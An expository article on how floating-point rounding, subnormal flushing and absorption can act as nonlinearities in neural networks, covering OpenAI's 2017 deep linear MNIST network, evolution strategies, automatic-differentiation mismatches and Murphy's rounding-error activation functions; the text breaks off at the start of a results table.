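# Neural networks that depend on floating-point rounding

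## How computers round numbers, and where rounding enters a neural network

The equations that describe neural networks use real numbers, but computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. Most multiplications and additions in a network have exact results that do not fit in those bits, so the computer stores a nearby number instead. The difference is the rounding error. This error is normally small enough to ignore, but in some trained networks rounding carries out part of the computation, and in others it changes the course of training or stops it.

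Linear layers are the simplest case. A linear layer multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. Two such layers in a row compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, the output of one linear layer with the matrix W₂W₁. In exact arithmetic, a stack of a hundred linear layers can therefore do no more than one. But a computer rounds the result of the first multiplication before doing the second, so W₂(W₁x) and (W₂W₁)x can differ. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network of linear layers whose trained weights use this difference. This is possible because of details in how computers store numbers.

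### The floating-point format

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent and a significand, and its value is ± significand × 2^exponent. An NVIDIA white paper on the arithmetic of its processors gives the example of −192, which equals −1.5 × 2⁷, so the sign is negative, the exponent is 7 and the significand is 1.5. Each format fixes the number of binary digits in the significand, which sets the precision, and the range of the exponent, which sets the range of sizes. A number is normal if its significand begins with the digit 1. The table covers the four formats that matter most for neural networks, using values from *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023).

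| Format | Significant binary digits | Smallest normal number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 11 | 6.10 × 10⁻⁵ (2⁻¹⁴) | 6.55 × 10⁴ |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ (2⁻¹²⁶) | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |
| float32 | 24 | 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ (2⁻¹²⁶) | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| float64 | 53 | 2.23 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ (2⁻¹⁰²²) | 1.80 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent range and precision. Experiments at Google suggested that training neural networks is more sensitive to exponent range than to precision, so bfloat16 has the same exponent range as float32 but a third of its significant digits.

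Floating-point numbers are unevenly spaced. *Taxonomy of Small Floating-Point Formats*, from the University of Washington's programming-languages group UW PLSE, includes a five-bit toy format whose finite values from zero upwards are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The gap between neighbouring values is 0.25 between 1 and 2, and 0.5 from 2 on. In every binary format, the gap doubles at each power of two in the normal range. The float32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.0000001 apart, and those just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart.

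When the exact result of an operation falls between two floating-point numbers, the usual rule is to return the nearer one. In the toy format 1.25 × 1.25 is exactly 1.5625, and the machine returns 1.5. If the exact result lies halfway, the rule picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is 0. The IEEE 754 standard, which most processors have followed since 1985, requires each basic operation to behave as if the machine first computed the exact result and then rounded it once. Hence, for any two numbers a and b and any basic operation on them,

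computed result = exact result × (1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ 2⁻ᵖ,

where p is the number of significant digits. For float32 the bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, for bfloat16 about 0.4%. Numerical analysts call this the standard model, and most of their error estimates rest on it. It holds only while results stay in the normal range.

### Near zero

The toy values 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are subnormal numbers. They already have the lowest exponent, so smaller values need more leading zeros in the significand, which leaves fewer digits of precision. The product 0.75 × 0.5 is 0.375, halfway between 0.25 and 0.5, and the tie rule returns 0.5, which is a third too large. Losing precision in this way, or rounding a nonzero result to zero, is called underflow. The absolute error stays below a fixed tiny amount, but the relative error can reach 100%.

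Unlike multiplication, addition and subtraction are always exact when the result is subnormal, as Boldo and colleagues point out, because every floating-point number is a whole multiple of the smallest subnormal.

That guarantee doesn't hold on machines that don't use subnormals. Supporting subnormals takes extra circuitry, and some processors handle them in slow software, so hardware makers often let the programmer switch them off. With this setting, called flush to zero, the machine returns 0 whenever a result would be subnormal. In NVIDIA's compiler, the option -ftz=true turns it on for float32. The gap between 0 and the smallest normal float32 number is then 2²³, or about 8.4 million, times as wide as the gap between that number and the next.

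OpenAI gives an example of addition under this setting, using min for the smallest normal number. The exact sum of 2.5 min, −1.6 min and min is 1.9 min. Adding the first two numbers first gives 0.9 min, which the machine flushes to 0, so the final answer is min. Adding the last two first gives −0.6 min, which the machine also flushes to 0, so the final answer is 2.5 min.

Two linear layers can compute a nonlinear function on a machine that flushes float16 subnormals to zero. Suppose each layer has one weight, 1/1024 in the first and 1024 in the second. In exact arithmetic, the pair would return its input. On this machine, the first layer turns an input of 1/16 into 2⁻¹⁴, the smallest positive normal number, and the second layer restores it to 1/16. But an input of 1/32 becomes 2⁻¹⁵, which the machine replaces with 0, and the second layer leaves it at 0. So every input smaller in size than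 1/16 comes out as 0, and every other finite float16 input comes out unchanged. This function isn't linear, because a linear function that sends 1/16 to 1/16 must also send 1/32 to 1/32.

Replacing the two layers with the single weight 1/1024 × 1024 = 1 removes the dead zone. Turning subnormals back on, without changing the weights, shrinks it by a factor of about 2,000, to inputs below about 0.00003.

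### Absorption and the order of addition

Rounding also matters far from zero. In float16, the numbers just above 2048 are 2 apart, so 2048 + 1 lies halfway between 2048 and 2050, and the computer rounds it to 2048. This loss of the smaller number is called absorption, and it can happen wherever a program adds numbers of very different sizes. A well-known example is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit in exact arithmetic. In floating-point arithmetic with rounding to nearest, it stops growing once the next term is too small to change the total.

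Because of absorption, floating-point addition is not associative, which means that regrouping the numbers can change their sum. In float16, (2048 + 1) + 1 is 2048, while 2048 + (1 + 1) is 2050. The discrepancy is usually much smaller than this. In an example from NVIDIA, the two groupings of three float32 numbers of similar size give neighbouring float32 numbers.

A neural network layer computes many such sums, since each of its outputs adds up many products of an input and a weight. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, define a layer that rounds every product, then adds the products from left to right and rounds after each addition. Real hardware splits the work among many parallel threads, and according to NVIDIA's developer pages, two runs on the same data may not agree bit for bit because floating-point addition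 is not associative.

Compilers also affect rounding. Many processors have a fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c with one rounding instead of two. If a = 1 + 2⁻²³ and c = −(1 + 2⁻²²) in float32, then a × a + c is 2⁻⁴⁶ with the fused instruction and 0 without it. Both results comply with the standard. Boldo and colleagues note that C and Fortran compilers may turn x × x − x × x into code whose result is often not zero. The same formula can therefore compute slightly different functions, depending on the chip, the compiler and the settings.

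### Layers, loss and training

An ordinary network is designed to avoid the collapse into one matrix. Each layer computes Wx + b, where b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and then applies an activation function to every entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU is not linear, the matrices before and after it cannot be combined into one, and additional layers let the network compute functions that a single layer cannot. Biases alone would not prevent the collapse, because W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ is still one matrix times x plus one constant.

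A network that classifies images or predicts words ends with one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The cross-entropy loss is then minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is near zero when that probability is near one.

Programs that compute softmax exactly as the formula is written fail easily. In *DeepStability*, Kloberdanz, Kloberdanz and Le (2022) give the example of the logits 10, 100 and 1000. The exponentials of 100 and 1000 exceed the largest number float32 can hold, so the machine records them as infinity, and dividing infinity by infinity gives NaN, the code for an undefined result. With −1000, −10,000 and −1,000,000, all the exponentials underflow to zero and the program divides zero by zero. They also used this naive softmax to train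 a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the network's weights became NaN after a couple of passes through the data.

The usual remedy is to subtract the largest logit, m, from every logit first. This changes nothing on paper, and the loss for the correct class y becomes

loss = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m) − (z_y − m).

No exponential can now exceed 1, and the largest logit contributes exactly 1 to the sum, so neither failure can occur. The program returns probabilities of 0, 0 and 1 for the logits 10, 100 and 1000. The other terms in the sum may be very small. If the network's answer is correct and absorption removes all of these terms, the loss is exactly zero, which is called softmax collapse.

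Kloberdanz and colleagues collected 252 code changes related to numerical stability from PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used neural network libraries. Overflow (results too large for the format) accounted for 47% of the errors, loss of precision for 34% and underflow for 16%. Developers treat all of these as defects to repair, which is sensible but gives them little reason to ask whether a network might be using one of them.

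Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Gradient descent computes the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a small step against its derivative. Adam, a popular variant, keeps a running average of each derivative and another of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so the step size depends little on the gradient's overall scale. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

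Rounding can prevent an update from changing a weight. If a bfloat16 weight equals 1 and the proposed change is −0.001, the nearest bfloat16 number to 0.999 is 1, so the weight doesn't change, even after a thousand such updates.

### What automatic differentiation computes

Software computes the gradient by automatic differentiation. It records the network's operations, looks up the derivative of each, and combines these derivatives with the chain rule. They are the derivatives of exact real-number operations. For the product w × x, the software uses x as the derivative with respect to w, and it has no derivative rule for the rounding that follows.

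A rounded operation is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero or does not exist. Hückelheim, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Automatic Differentiation Pitfalls*, observe that at the level of bits every program has discrete inputs and outputs and so cannot be differentiated. A tool for automatic differentiation therefore works at a chosen level of abstraction and assumes that the operations at that level are accurate. The derivative can depend on the level chosen. If a program computes sines from a lookup table, differentiating at the level of the sine gives the cosine, but differentiating through the table gives zero almost everywhere.

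Automatic differentiation still misses rounding when applied to machine code. *Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation of Compiled Programs* (Aehle, Blühdorn and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that differentiates compiled programs, and lists a trick for which the tool gives the wrong derivative. Adding 1.5 × 2⁵² to a moderately sized float64 number and then subtracting it rounds the number to an integer, because float64 numbers near 1.5 × 2⁵² are exactly 1 apart. For example, 2.3 becomes 2. The result is a step function whose slope is zero between jumps, but the tool reports a slope of 1 because it differentiates the two operations as if they were exact.

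The two-layer example has the same flaw. Automatic differentiation multiplies 1/1024 by 1024 and gets a slope of 1 for every input, including those in the dead zone, where the output is always 0. Gradient descent on such a network would use the slope of a different function from the one the machine computes.

Some mismatches of this kind are not caused by rounding. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) discuss the example of ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*. At x = 0, the standard software gives a slope of 0, but the true slope is 1. They prove that this cannot happen in a network with a separate bias for every neuron. The proof covers all real-valued weights, including every weight a machine can store, but it assumes that the operations are exact, so it does not rule out mismatches caused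 by rounding.

Computing gradients also involves rounding. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) notes that near the end of training, the gradients of individual examples may still be large while their sum is close to zero, and adding large numbers that nearly cancel can lose precision. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) returns to the two linear layers. A program can compute ABx as two matrix multiplications or as one multiplication by the matrix AB, and automatic differentiation can give different gradients for the two, even where they define the same function.

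Park and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU and five other common activation functions in bfloat16, float32 or float64, a seven-layer network can produce any chosen outputs over a wide range of inputs while automatic differentiation returns almost any chosen gradients. Their construction adds two networks together. The first supplies the outputs, and its gradient is zero because repeated multiplication by small weights shrinks it to zero during backpropagation. The second supplies the gradients and outputs zero everywhere. The combined network needs a separate detector for every possible input, so nobody will ever train one like it, but its existence proves that a computed gradient need not describe the function the same machine computes.

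### Marr's levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representation and algorithm it uses, and the physical form that carries the algorithm out. A cash register, for example, computes sums. It may do so by adding digits from right to left and carrying, using either wheels or transistors. Someone who wants to know how the register adds can usually ignore which of these it uses. For a neural network, the first level might be recognising digits, the second the weights and the equations of the layers, and the third the number format, the flush-to-zero setting, the order of additions and the chip.

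Explaining a trained network can require knowing how the machine treats small numbers. In the two-layer example, the equations predict the wrong output for every nonzero input below 1/16, and studying the two weights more closely would not reveal this. Almost everyone ignores bit-level arithmetic when explaining networks, with some justification. A relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ per operation rarely changes a prediction, and an explanation in terms of equations carries over from one machine to the next. Hückelheim and colleagues rightly call the bit-level view "clearly unhelpful" for computing derivatives.

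Rounding can matter to such an explanation in two ways. It may be part of the function that the finished network computes, as in the dead zone, so that copying the weights to a machine with different arithmetic changes the outputs. Or it may act during training, as when rounding keeps a bfloat16 weight from changing. The finished weights may then give nearly the same outputs on any machine, even though training ended at those weights because of rounding. One can detect the first effect by running the frozen weights again in another format or with subnormals switched on, but detecting the second requires repeating the training.

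## Underflow as an activation function: the deep linear network of 2017

In September 2017 OpenAI published a short article by Jakob Foerster about a deep linear network, one without activation functions between its layers, that classifies handwritten digits. According to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013), such networks do poorly on complex problems. Foerster's network nevertheless labelled 96.7% of unseen digits correctly, several percentage points more than linear classifiers usually do. Foerster attributed the difference to flush to zero.

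### The published code

Foerster included the network's TensorFlow code. The input is an image of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. The network has two hidden layers of 512 units each and an output layer of 10 units, one per digit. It has 669,706 weights and biases in total.

Unusually, the code divides the result of the first layer by a constant, 2¹²⁵ (about 4 × 10³⁷), so the numbers in the hidden layers are around 10⁻³⁸. It divides the biases of the later layers by the same constant, to match, and multiplies the final scores by it to restore their ordinary size. In exact arithmetic these steps cancel, and the constant has no effect on the output.

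In float32 the smallest normal number is 2⁻¹²⁶, so the scaled values lie at the edge of the normal range. What happens to them depends on which software does the arithmetic. TensorFlow's developers compiled its own GPU operations with flush to zero switched on, but for matrix multiplication TensorFlow calls cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that keeps subnormals.

Suppose a unit in the first layer has the value a before the division. Afterwards it holds a/2¹²⁵, which is subnormal whenever |a| is below 1/2, and TensorFlow replaces it with 0. Measured in rescaled units, meaning the stored number times 2¹²⁵, the division therefore applies the function

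φ(a) = a if |a| ≥ 1/2, and φ(a) = 0 otherwise.

Foerster did not write this function down, but it follows from the code and the float32 format. Except at exactly ±1/2, it matches hard shrinkage, which PyTorch offers as an activation function with a default threshold of 1/2. Every float32 network on such a machine has a dead zone of this kind, but it normally covers only numbers below 10⁻³⁸, where no activation of interest falls. The scaling widens the dead zone to the size of the activations. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, more than half of the units in each hidden layer are inside the dead zone before training begins, according to a rough calculation from the code's random starting weights.

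Steps other than the division also flush. NVIDIA's *Parallel Thread Execution ISA Version 7.0*, the reference manual for the instructions its graphics processors run, specifies that addition, multiplication and division with flushing turn both subnormal inputs and subnormal results into zero. Applying that rule to the code line by line gives the following, where h₁ and h₂ are the values of the two hidden layers.

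| Step | Software | Effect in rescaled units |
|---|---|---|
| xW₁ + b₁ | cuBLAS, then TensorFlow | None, since the numbers have ordinary size |
| Divide by 2¹²⁵ to get h₁ | TensorFlow | φ acts on every value |
| h₁W₂ | cuBLAS | Subnormals survive |
| b₂ / 2¹²⁵ | TensorFlow | φ acts on every bias |
| Add the two to get h₂ | TensorFlow | φ acts on both inputs and on the sum |
| h₂W₃ | cuBLAS | Subnormals survive |
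| b₃ / 2¹²⁵, then add | TensorFlow | φ acts on the biases, both inputs and the sum |
| Multiply by 2¹²⁵ | TensorFlow | None, since no subnormals remain |

Apart from ordinary rounding, the network that the machine runs is therefore

h₁ = φ(xW₁ + b₁)
h₂ = φ(φ(h₁W₂) + φ(b₂))
output = φ(φ(h₂W₃) + φ(b₃)).

The biases b₂ and b₃ start at zero and have no effect until their magnitude reaches 1/2. The biases b₁ are added before the division, so they work normally.

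The network also needs cuBLAS to keep subnormals. The second layer's weights start with a standard deviation of 1/16, and most hidden values are below 1, so nearly every product of a weight and a hidden value is subnormal. If subnormals are kept, 512 of these products can add up to more than the threshold, and φ acts on the total. If the matrix multiplication also flushed subnormals to zero, it would lose almost all of the products before adding them, and the untrained network would output zeros for any image. This might well happen on a CPU. According to a note in *remove denormal flushing in fp32tobf16 for avx & avx512*, a proposed change to Eigen, the library behind TensorFlow's CPU arithmetic, TensorFlow sets the treatment of subnormals when it creates a CPU worker thread. TensorFlow's source code has a setting for this that flushes subnormal results to zero and also treats subnormal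 inputs as zero.

One of the article's two arithmetic examples fails under NVIDIA's rule about inputs. Foerster took a = 0.4 min, b = 0.5 min and c = 1/min, where min is again the smallest normal number, and argued that (a + b) × c gives 0 while a × c + b × c gives 0.9. But a and b are themselves subnormal. An operation that flushes its inputs treats both as zero, so both expressions give 0, and if subnormals are kept, both give 0.9. The article's other example, the sum of 2.5 min, −1.6 min and min, works because it starts from normal numbers. Using normal numbers fixes the failed example too. With a = 1.5 min, b = −min and c = 2, the machine computes (a + b) × c as 0 and a × c + b × c as min.

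### Computing exclusive-or

The exclusive-or function shows what φ adds. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No linear layer can compute it, even with a bias, because the layer's outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1) always have the same sum as its outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1). For exclusive-or, these sums are 0 and 2.

Two hidden units with dead zones are enough. One adds the inputs with weights of 1, the other with weights of 1/4, and the output layer combines them with weights 1 and −4:

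output = φ(x₁ + x₂) − 4φ((x₁ + x₂)/4).

| x₁ + x₂ | φ(x₁ + x₂) | φ((x₁ + x₂)/4) | Output with flushing | Output with subnormals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

When only one input is 1, the unit with weights of 1/4 should hold 2⁻¹²⁷, which is subnormal, so TensorFlow replaces it with 0 and nothing cancels the other unit. When both inputs are 1, it holds 2⁻¹²⁶, the smallest normal number, and the two units cancel exactly. The network therefore computes exclusive-or. On a machine that keeps subnormals, 2⁻¹²⁷ is stored exactly, so the units cancel for every input and the same weights compute the constant 0.

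The trick also works for other thresholds. For any k above 1, φ(a) − kφ(a/k) equals a when 1/2 ≤ |a| < k/2 and 0 otherwise. A pair of units can therefore respond only to a chosen band of values. Later layers can combine these responses, which is what Foerster meant by features that are nonlinear combinations of lower-level ones.

### Why backpropagation misses the dead zone

Evolution strategies, rather than ordinary gradient descent, found the weights that exploit the dead zone. Foerster used backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients by automatic differentiation, only for the comparison network, which performed like a linear classifier.

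As in the earlier two-layer example, automatic differentiation gives a slope of 1 everywhere, even inside the dead zone. It also does not account for the jump of 1/2 that φ makes at each edge.

According to the software's gradient, when the exclusive-or network receives the input (1, 0), raising the relevant weight of the small unit from 1/4 should lower the output steadily, by 4 for each unit of weight. On the machine, the output stays at 1 until the weight reaches 1/2, then drops to −1. The gradient does not reflect this threshold, though the solution depends entirely on which side of it each value falls. The software also computes nonzero gradients for the biases b₂ and b₃, which have no effect on the output.

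Foerster wrote that training a network to exploit these nonlinearities by backpropagation "would be difficult or impossible", of which "difficult" is the safer claim. Backpropagation computes the error from the flushed values of the forward pass, so a network that already had the exclusive-or weights would make no errors. With squared error as its loss, its gradient would be zero and it would keep those weights. But backpropagation has no reliable way to reach them. It can do better with other kinds of rounding, since networks trained by gradient descent have learned to use rounding far from zero.

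### How evolution strategies find it

Evolution strategies estimate a gradient by running the network many times with slightly different weights. The version by Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, came out of OpenAI six months before Foerster's article. It begins by drawing n lists of normally distributed random numbers, ε₁ to εₙ, with one number for each weight. It runs the network with the weights θ + σεᵢ for each list, where σ sets the size of the changes, and records a score Fᵢ. Then it updates the weights by

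θ ← θ + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ,

where α is the step size. Changes that scored well pull the weights towards themselves, and changes that scored badly push them away.

Every score comes from an actual run, so it reflects how the hardware handled small numbers. Suppose a unit has the value 0.45, just inside the dead zone, and the random changes shift it up or down by 0.1. It outputs 0.55 when shifted up and 0 when shifted down. The estimated slope is therefore 0.55/0.2 = 2.75, which shows that the output changes sharply nearby, although the exact slope at 0.45 is zero. Salimans and colleagues also tested changes in opposite pairs like this to reduce the noise in the estimate.

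Averaged over many random changes, the method follows the gradient of what they call a "Gaussian-blurred version" of the original objective. Blurring makes the jumps smooth. If the changes shift a unit's value a by normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, with density p, the blurred φ has the slope

P(|a + noise| ≥ 1/2) + ½ [p(½ − a) + p(½ + a)].

The probability is the share of shifted values that land outside the dead zone, where φ has a slope of 1. The terms in brackets come from the two jumps. For σ = 0.1, the slope is nearly 0 in the middle of the dead zone, about 2.5 at its edges, and 1 far outside. Automatic differentiation would return 1 in all three places.

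Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that if the size of the changes, σ, shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights, the update approaches the ordinary derivative at the current weights. Their proof allows functions with jumps, provided that the function is smooth near those weights. In that limit the update would still account for the zero slope of a unit in the dead zone, which automatic differentiation misses, but not for the jump beyond the zone. Foerster's changes must have been large enough to carry some values across a threshold. OpenAI published neither their size nor the number of runs per update.

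This way of training takes a lot of computation, because each run returns a single number for all 669,706 weights. Salimans and colleagues note that for general problems with jumps or kinks, the number of steps required grows in proportion to the number of weights. They add that in practice it depends on the difficulty of the problem, and that larger networks did slightly better in their experiments. They also expected methods that don't use gradients to suit low-precision hardware, where computed gradients can be biased. Foerster's network is an extreme case of this bias, because the computed gradient omits its nonlinearity entirely.

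### The results on handwritten digits

Foerster trained the network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It reached 94% accuracy on the training images and 92% on the test images when trained with backpropagation. Accuracy rose to over 99% on the training images and 96.7% on the test images when the network was trained with evolution strategies and its activations were scaled down into the range where float32 is nonlinear.

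Other measurements of linear classifiers agree with the backpropagation figures. In *Experimental observation on a low-rank tensor model for eigenvalue problems* (2023), a single-layer linear network reached about 92% on MNIST and a nonlinear network about 98%. Greydanus (2020) gives 94% for logistic regression, a linear classifier, and more than 99% for a nonlinear network. Foerster's 96.7% on the test images falls between the linear and nonlinear figures.

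No linear classifier can label every MNIST training image correctly. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, checked for each pair of digits whether a flat boundary can separate all the training images of one digit from all those of the other. No such boundary exists for seven pairs, including 3 and 5, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9, whereas a linear classifier that labelled every training image correctly would separate every pair. This rules out 100% training accuracy but not 99%, and Hajnal did not calculate the highest accuracy a linear classifier can reach.

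The evidence that the dead zone explains the improvement is therefore good but indirect. Evolution strategies may instead have found a better linear classifier than backpropagation did, because they can maximise accuracy directly, while backpropagation minimises a loss that is not the same as the number of errors. Foerster did not state which score the method used. A linear classifier tuned for accuracy might beat 94% on the training images, but a change of optimiser alone seems unlikely to remove five out of six errors.

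OpenAI did not report two tests that would have settled the question. The simpler one is to run the trained weights in float64, or in float32 with subnormals kept throughout, so that the network is linear apart from tiny rounding errors. If the network's accuracy depended on the dead zone, it should fall to the level of a linear classifier or lower, since the weights had adapted to a function that was no longer there. Adding φ as an explicit activation function, still in float64, should then restore the accuracy.

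The article also didn't report a network trained by evolution strategies with activations of ordinary size, which would have separated the effects of the optimiser and the scaling. It's unclear whether the network trained by backpropagation used the scaled code. If it did, its forward pass had the same dead zones and backpropagation failed to exploit them, which would support Foerster's account of what gradients don't capture. Otherwise, the two networks differed in both training method and scaling. The article gives one set of accuracies, with no repeated runs.

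### From underflow to clipping

No one appears to have published a replication. Foerster suggested extending the idea to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, and to language modelling. Eight years later Sarkar and colleagues, with Foerster among the senior authors, did both at once. They cite the 2017 network as a design unsuitable for backpropagation that evolution strategies made possible.

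Their language model, EGG, is a six-layer recurrent network that predicts text one character at a time. It stores its weights as int8 values, which are whole numbers from −128 to 127, and has no explicit activation functions. When a result is too large for the format, the hardware clips it to the end of the range, and this clipping supplies the nonlinearity. Unlike Foerster's mechanism, clipping acts on the largest numbers instead of the smallest. It is also an intended part of the design, whereas the dead zone in Foerster's network was a by-product of a compiler setting.

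Sarkar and colleagues trained EGG using up to 1,048,576 variants of the network per update, whereas Salimans and colleagues had used at most 1,440 in earlier work with evolution strategies. This was practical because they built each random change to a weight matrix from two thin matrices, which let the variants share most of the computation. EGG reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text (lower is better), compared with 3.58 for a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained in float32 by backpropagation. The two models differ in architecture, number format and training method, so the comparison does not measure how much clipping contributed. EGG has no activation functions and is designed to get its nonlinearity from its arithmetic instead.

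## Rounding as an activation function in networks trained by gradient descent

The dead zone in the 2017 network needed numbers near 10⁻³⁸, but rounding can also make a linear formula nonlinear for numbers of ordinary size. The trick of adding and then subtracting a constant to round float64 numbers to integers also works in float32, with 12,582,912 as the constant.

This constant is 1.5 × 2²³, and float32 numbers around it are exactly 1 apart, so the output is a staircase of whole numbers.

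| x | Exact sum | Stored sum | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 12,582,914.3 | 12,582,914 | 2 |
| 2.5 | 12,582,914.5 | 12,582,914 | 2 |
| 2.7 | 12,582,914.7 | 12,582,915 | 3 |
| −0.6 | 12,582,911.4 | 12,582,911 | −1 |

Cuoq (2013) points out in *Rounding float to nearest integer, part 3* that only the addition rounds, since the subtraction is exact. *Emulate rounding to the nearest integer*, a developer's note in Google's SwiftShader graphics software, explains the factor of 1.5. With 2²³ alone, a negative x would put the sum just below 2²³, where float32 numbers are 1/2 apart, so −0.6 would round to −0.5. With 1.5 × 2²³, the method works for any x between about −4.2 million and 4.2 million.

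Programmers have long used this trick on purpose. The widely used C library glibc uses it in its sine code, according to Aehle and colleagues. *Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging* (He and Panchekha, 2026) presents a tool that looks for harmful rounding errors. The tool ignores this pattern because the errors are "purposeful, not accidental".

### A derivative for a staircase

The true derivative of rounding is 0 almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot use it to learn. Suppose a network has one weight w, its output is w rounded to the nearest integer, and the target is 3. At w = 2.25 the output is 2, and it stays 2 under any tiny change to w. The true gradient is therefore 0, and gradient descent never changes w.

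Automatic differentiation gives an incorrect slope of 1, but gradient descent with this slope, the loss ½(output − 3)² and a step size of 0.1 still trains the network correctly. It raises w to 2.35, 2.45 and then 2.55, where the output is 3, the error is zero and w stops changing.

Engineers who train networks for low-precision hardware make the same substitution deliberately. They round in the forward pass and use a slope of 1 in the backward pass. This method is called the straight-through estimator, and a derivative used in place of the true one is called a surrogate derivative. Do Nascimento (2023), in *Hyperblock Floating Point*, describes the method as "ubiquitously used" and mentions an alternative that rescales the gradient to reduce the error the substitution causes.

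Whether automatic differentiation gives a useful slope depends on how the program is written. PyTorch's built-in rounding function computes the same staircase but has a derivative of 0. UW PLSE's *A Program whose Automatic Derivative is Wrong on All Inputs* (2026) gives an example of the opposite error. Its program returns its input unchanged, so the slope should be 1, but automatic differentiation gives 0 for every floating-point number. The program doubles, halves or subtracts 1 from a positive input until it reaches exactly 1, returns the constant 1.0, and then reverses the steps. The derivative of a constant is 0, and reversing the steps keeps it at 0. Changing "return 1.0" to "return x" leaves the function unchanged and corrects the derivative everywhere except at 0.

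Another option is to measure the slope over a wider interval. Hückelheim and colleagues approximate an integral with a finite set of sample points, which turns a smooth function into a staircase. Finer steps make the staircase's values more accurate, but its derivative remains 0 almost everywhere. Finite differences, which compare the outputs at two separated inputs, approach the slope of the original function.

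### Building a nonlinear function from multiplications

Tom Murphy VII smoothed the slope in a similar way to train working networks that use rounding error as their activation function. He described them in *GradIEEEnt half decent* (2023), published in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*, and released the source code. The paper is one of the "serious realizations of joke ideas" that SIGBOVIK, a humorous conference at Carnegie Mellon University, invites.

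Murphy's activation functions may only add constants, multiply by constants and add the results together, so in exact arithmetic each is a straight line. He used float16 because its rounding errors are large. The simplest function, plus64, is x + 64 − 64. Float16 numbers are 1/16 apart just above 64 and 1/32 apart just below it, so the steps are twice as wide for positive inputs as for negative ones. This gives 49 possible outputs between −1 and 1. Murphy's figure of 25 is the count for 128, another constant he discusses.

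Murphy's main function, grad1, multiplies its input by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then by 1.3232421875, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1 in float16. The function would be the line 1.0365x in exact arithmetic, but its float16 graph is a zig-zag, which he attributes to accumulated rounding error.

The shape follows exactly from the spacing of float16 numbers. Between 1/2 and 1, they are 1/2048 apart. Multiplying x by 1 − 1/2048 should lower it by x/2048, which is more than half that gap but less than all of it, so rounding to the nearest float16 number lowers x by a whole gap. Between 1/4 and 1/2, both the gap and the reduction are half as large, so the same thing happens, and so on down to the smallest normal number. Each multiplication therefore moves x to the next float16 number below it. Five hundred multiplications take 1 down to 1 − 500/2048 = 0.755859375, the value Murphy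 reports, whereas exact arithmetic gives 0.78333.

An input between 0.744 and 1 stays above 1/2 throughout and decreases by a fixed amount. An input between 0.5 and 0.744 drops below 1/2 partway through, after which each step is half as large. After the final multiplication, grad1 has a slope of about 1.32 in the upper interval and 0.66 in the lower one. The pattern repeats at half the size between 1/4 and 1/2, and again below that.

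| x | Exact arithmetic | float16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.25 |
| 0.372 | 0.386 | 0.331 |
| 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.5 |
| 0.744 | 0.771 | 0.662 |
| 1 | 1.037 | 1 |

Automatic differentiation would give a slope close to 1 for every input and miss the zig-zag. The exact derivative would not help either, because grad1 consists of tiny steps at the finest scale. Murphy instead computed the function for all 65,536 float16 bit patterns, stored the results in a table, and calculated the slopes from it, using a low-pass filter to smooth out the tiny steps. Backpropagation looked up these slopes. For plus64 he used a slope of 1, as in the straight-through estimator.

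During training, only the forward pass used float16 arithmetic. Murphy kept the gradients and weights in float32, after an attempt to do everything in float16 had worked badly. The finished networks need only float16 additions and multiplications.

### How the networks scored

Murphy trained networks on MNIST, on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories) and on chess positions. The chess network predicted the score that Stockfish, a strong chess program, gives a position. A prediction counted as correct if it favoured the same player as Stockfish's score. For each task, he kept the architecture and starting weights the same and changed only the activation function. The MNIST network had two convolutional layers, which apply the same weights to many patches of the image, followed by two sparsely connected layers and a linear output layer.

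| Activation function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
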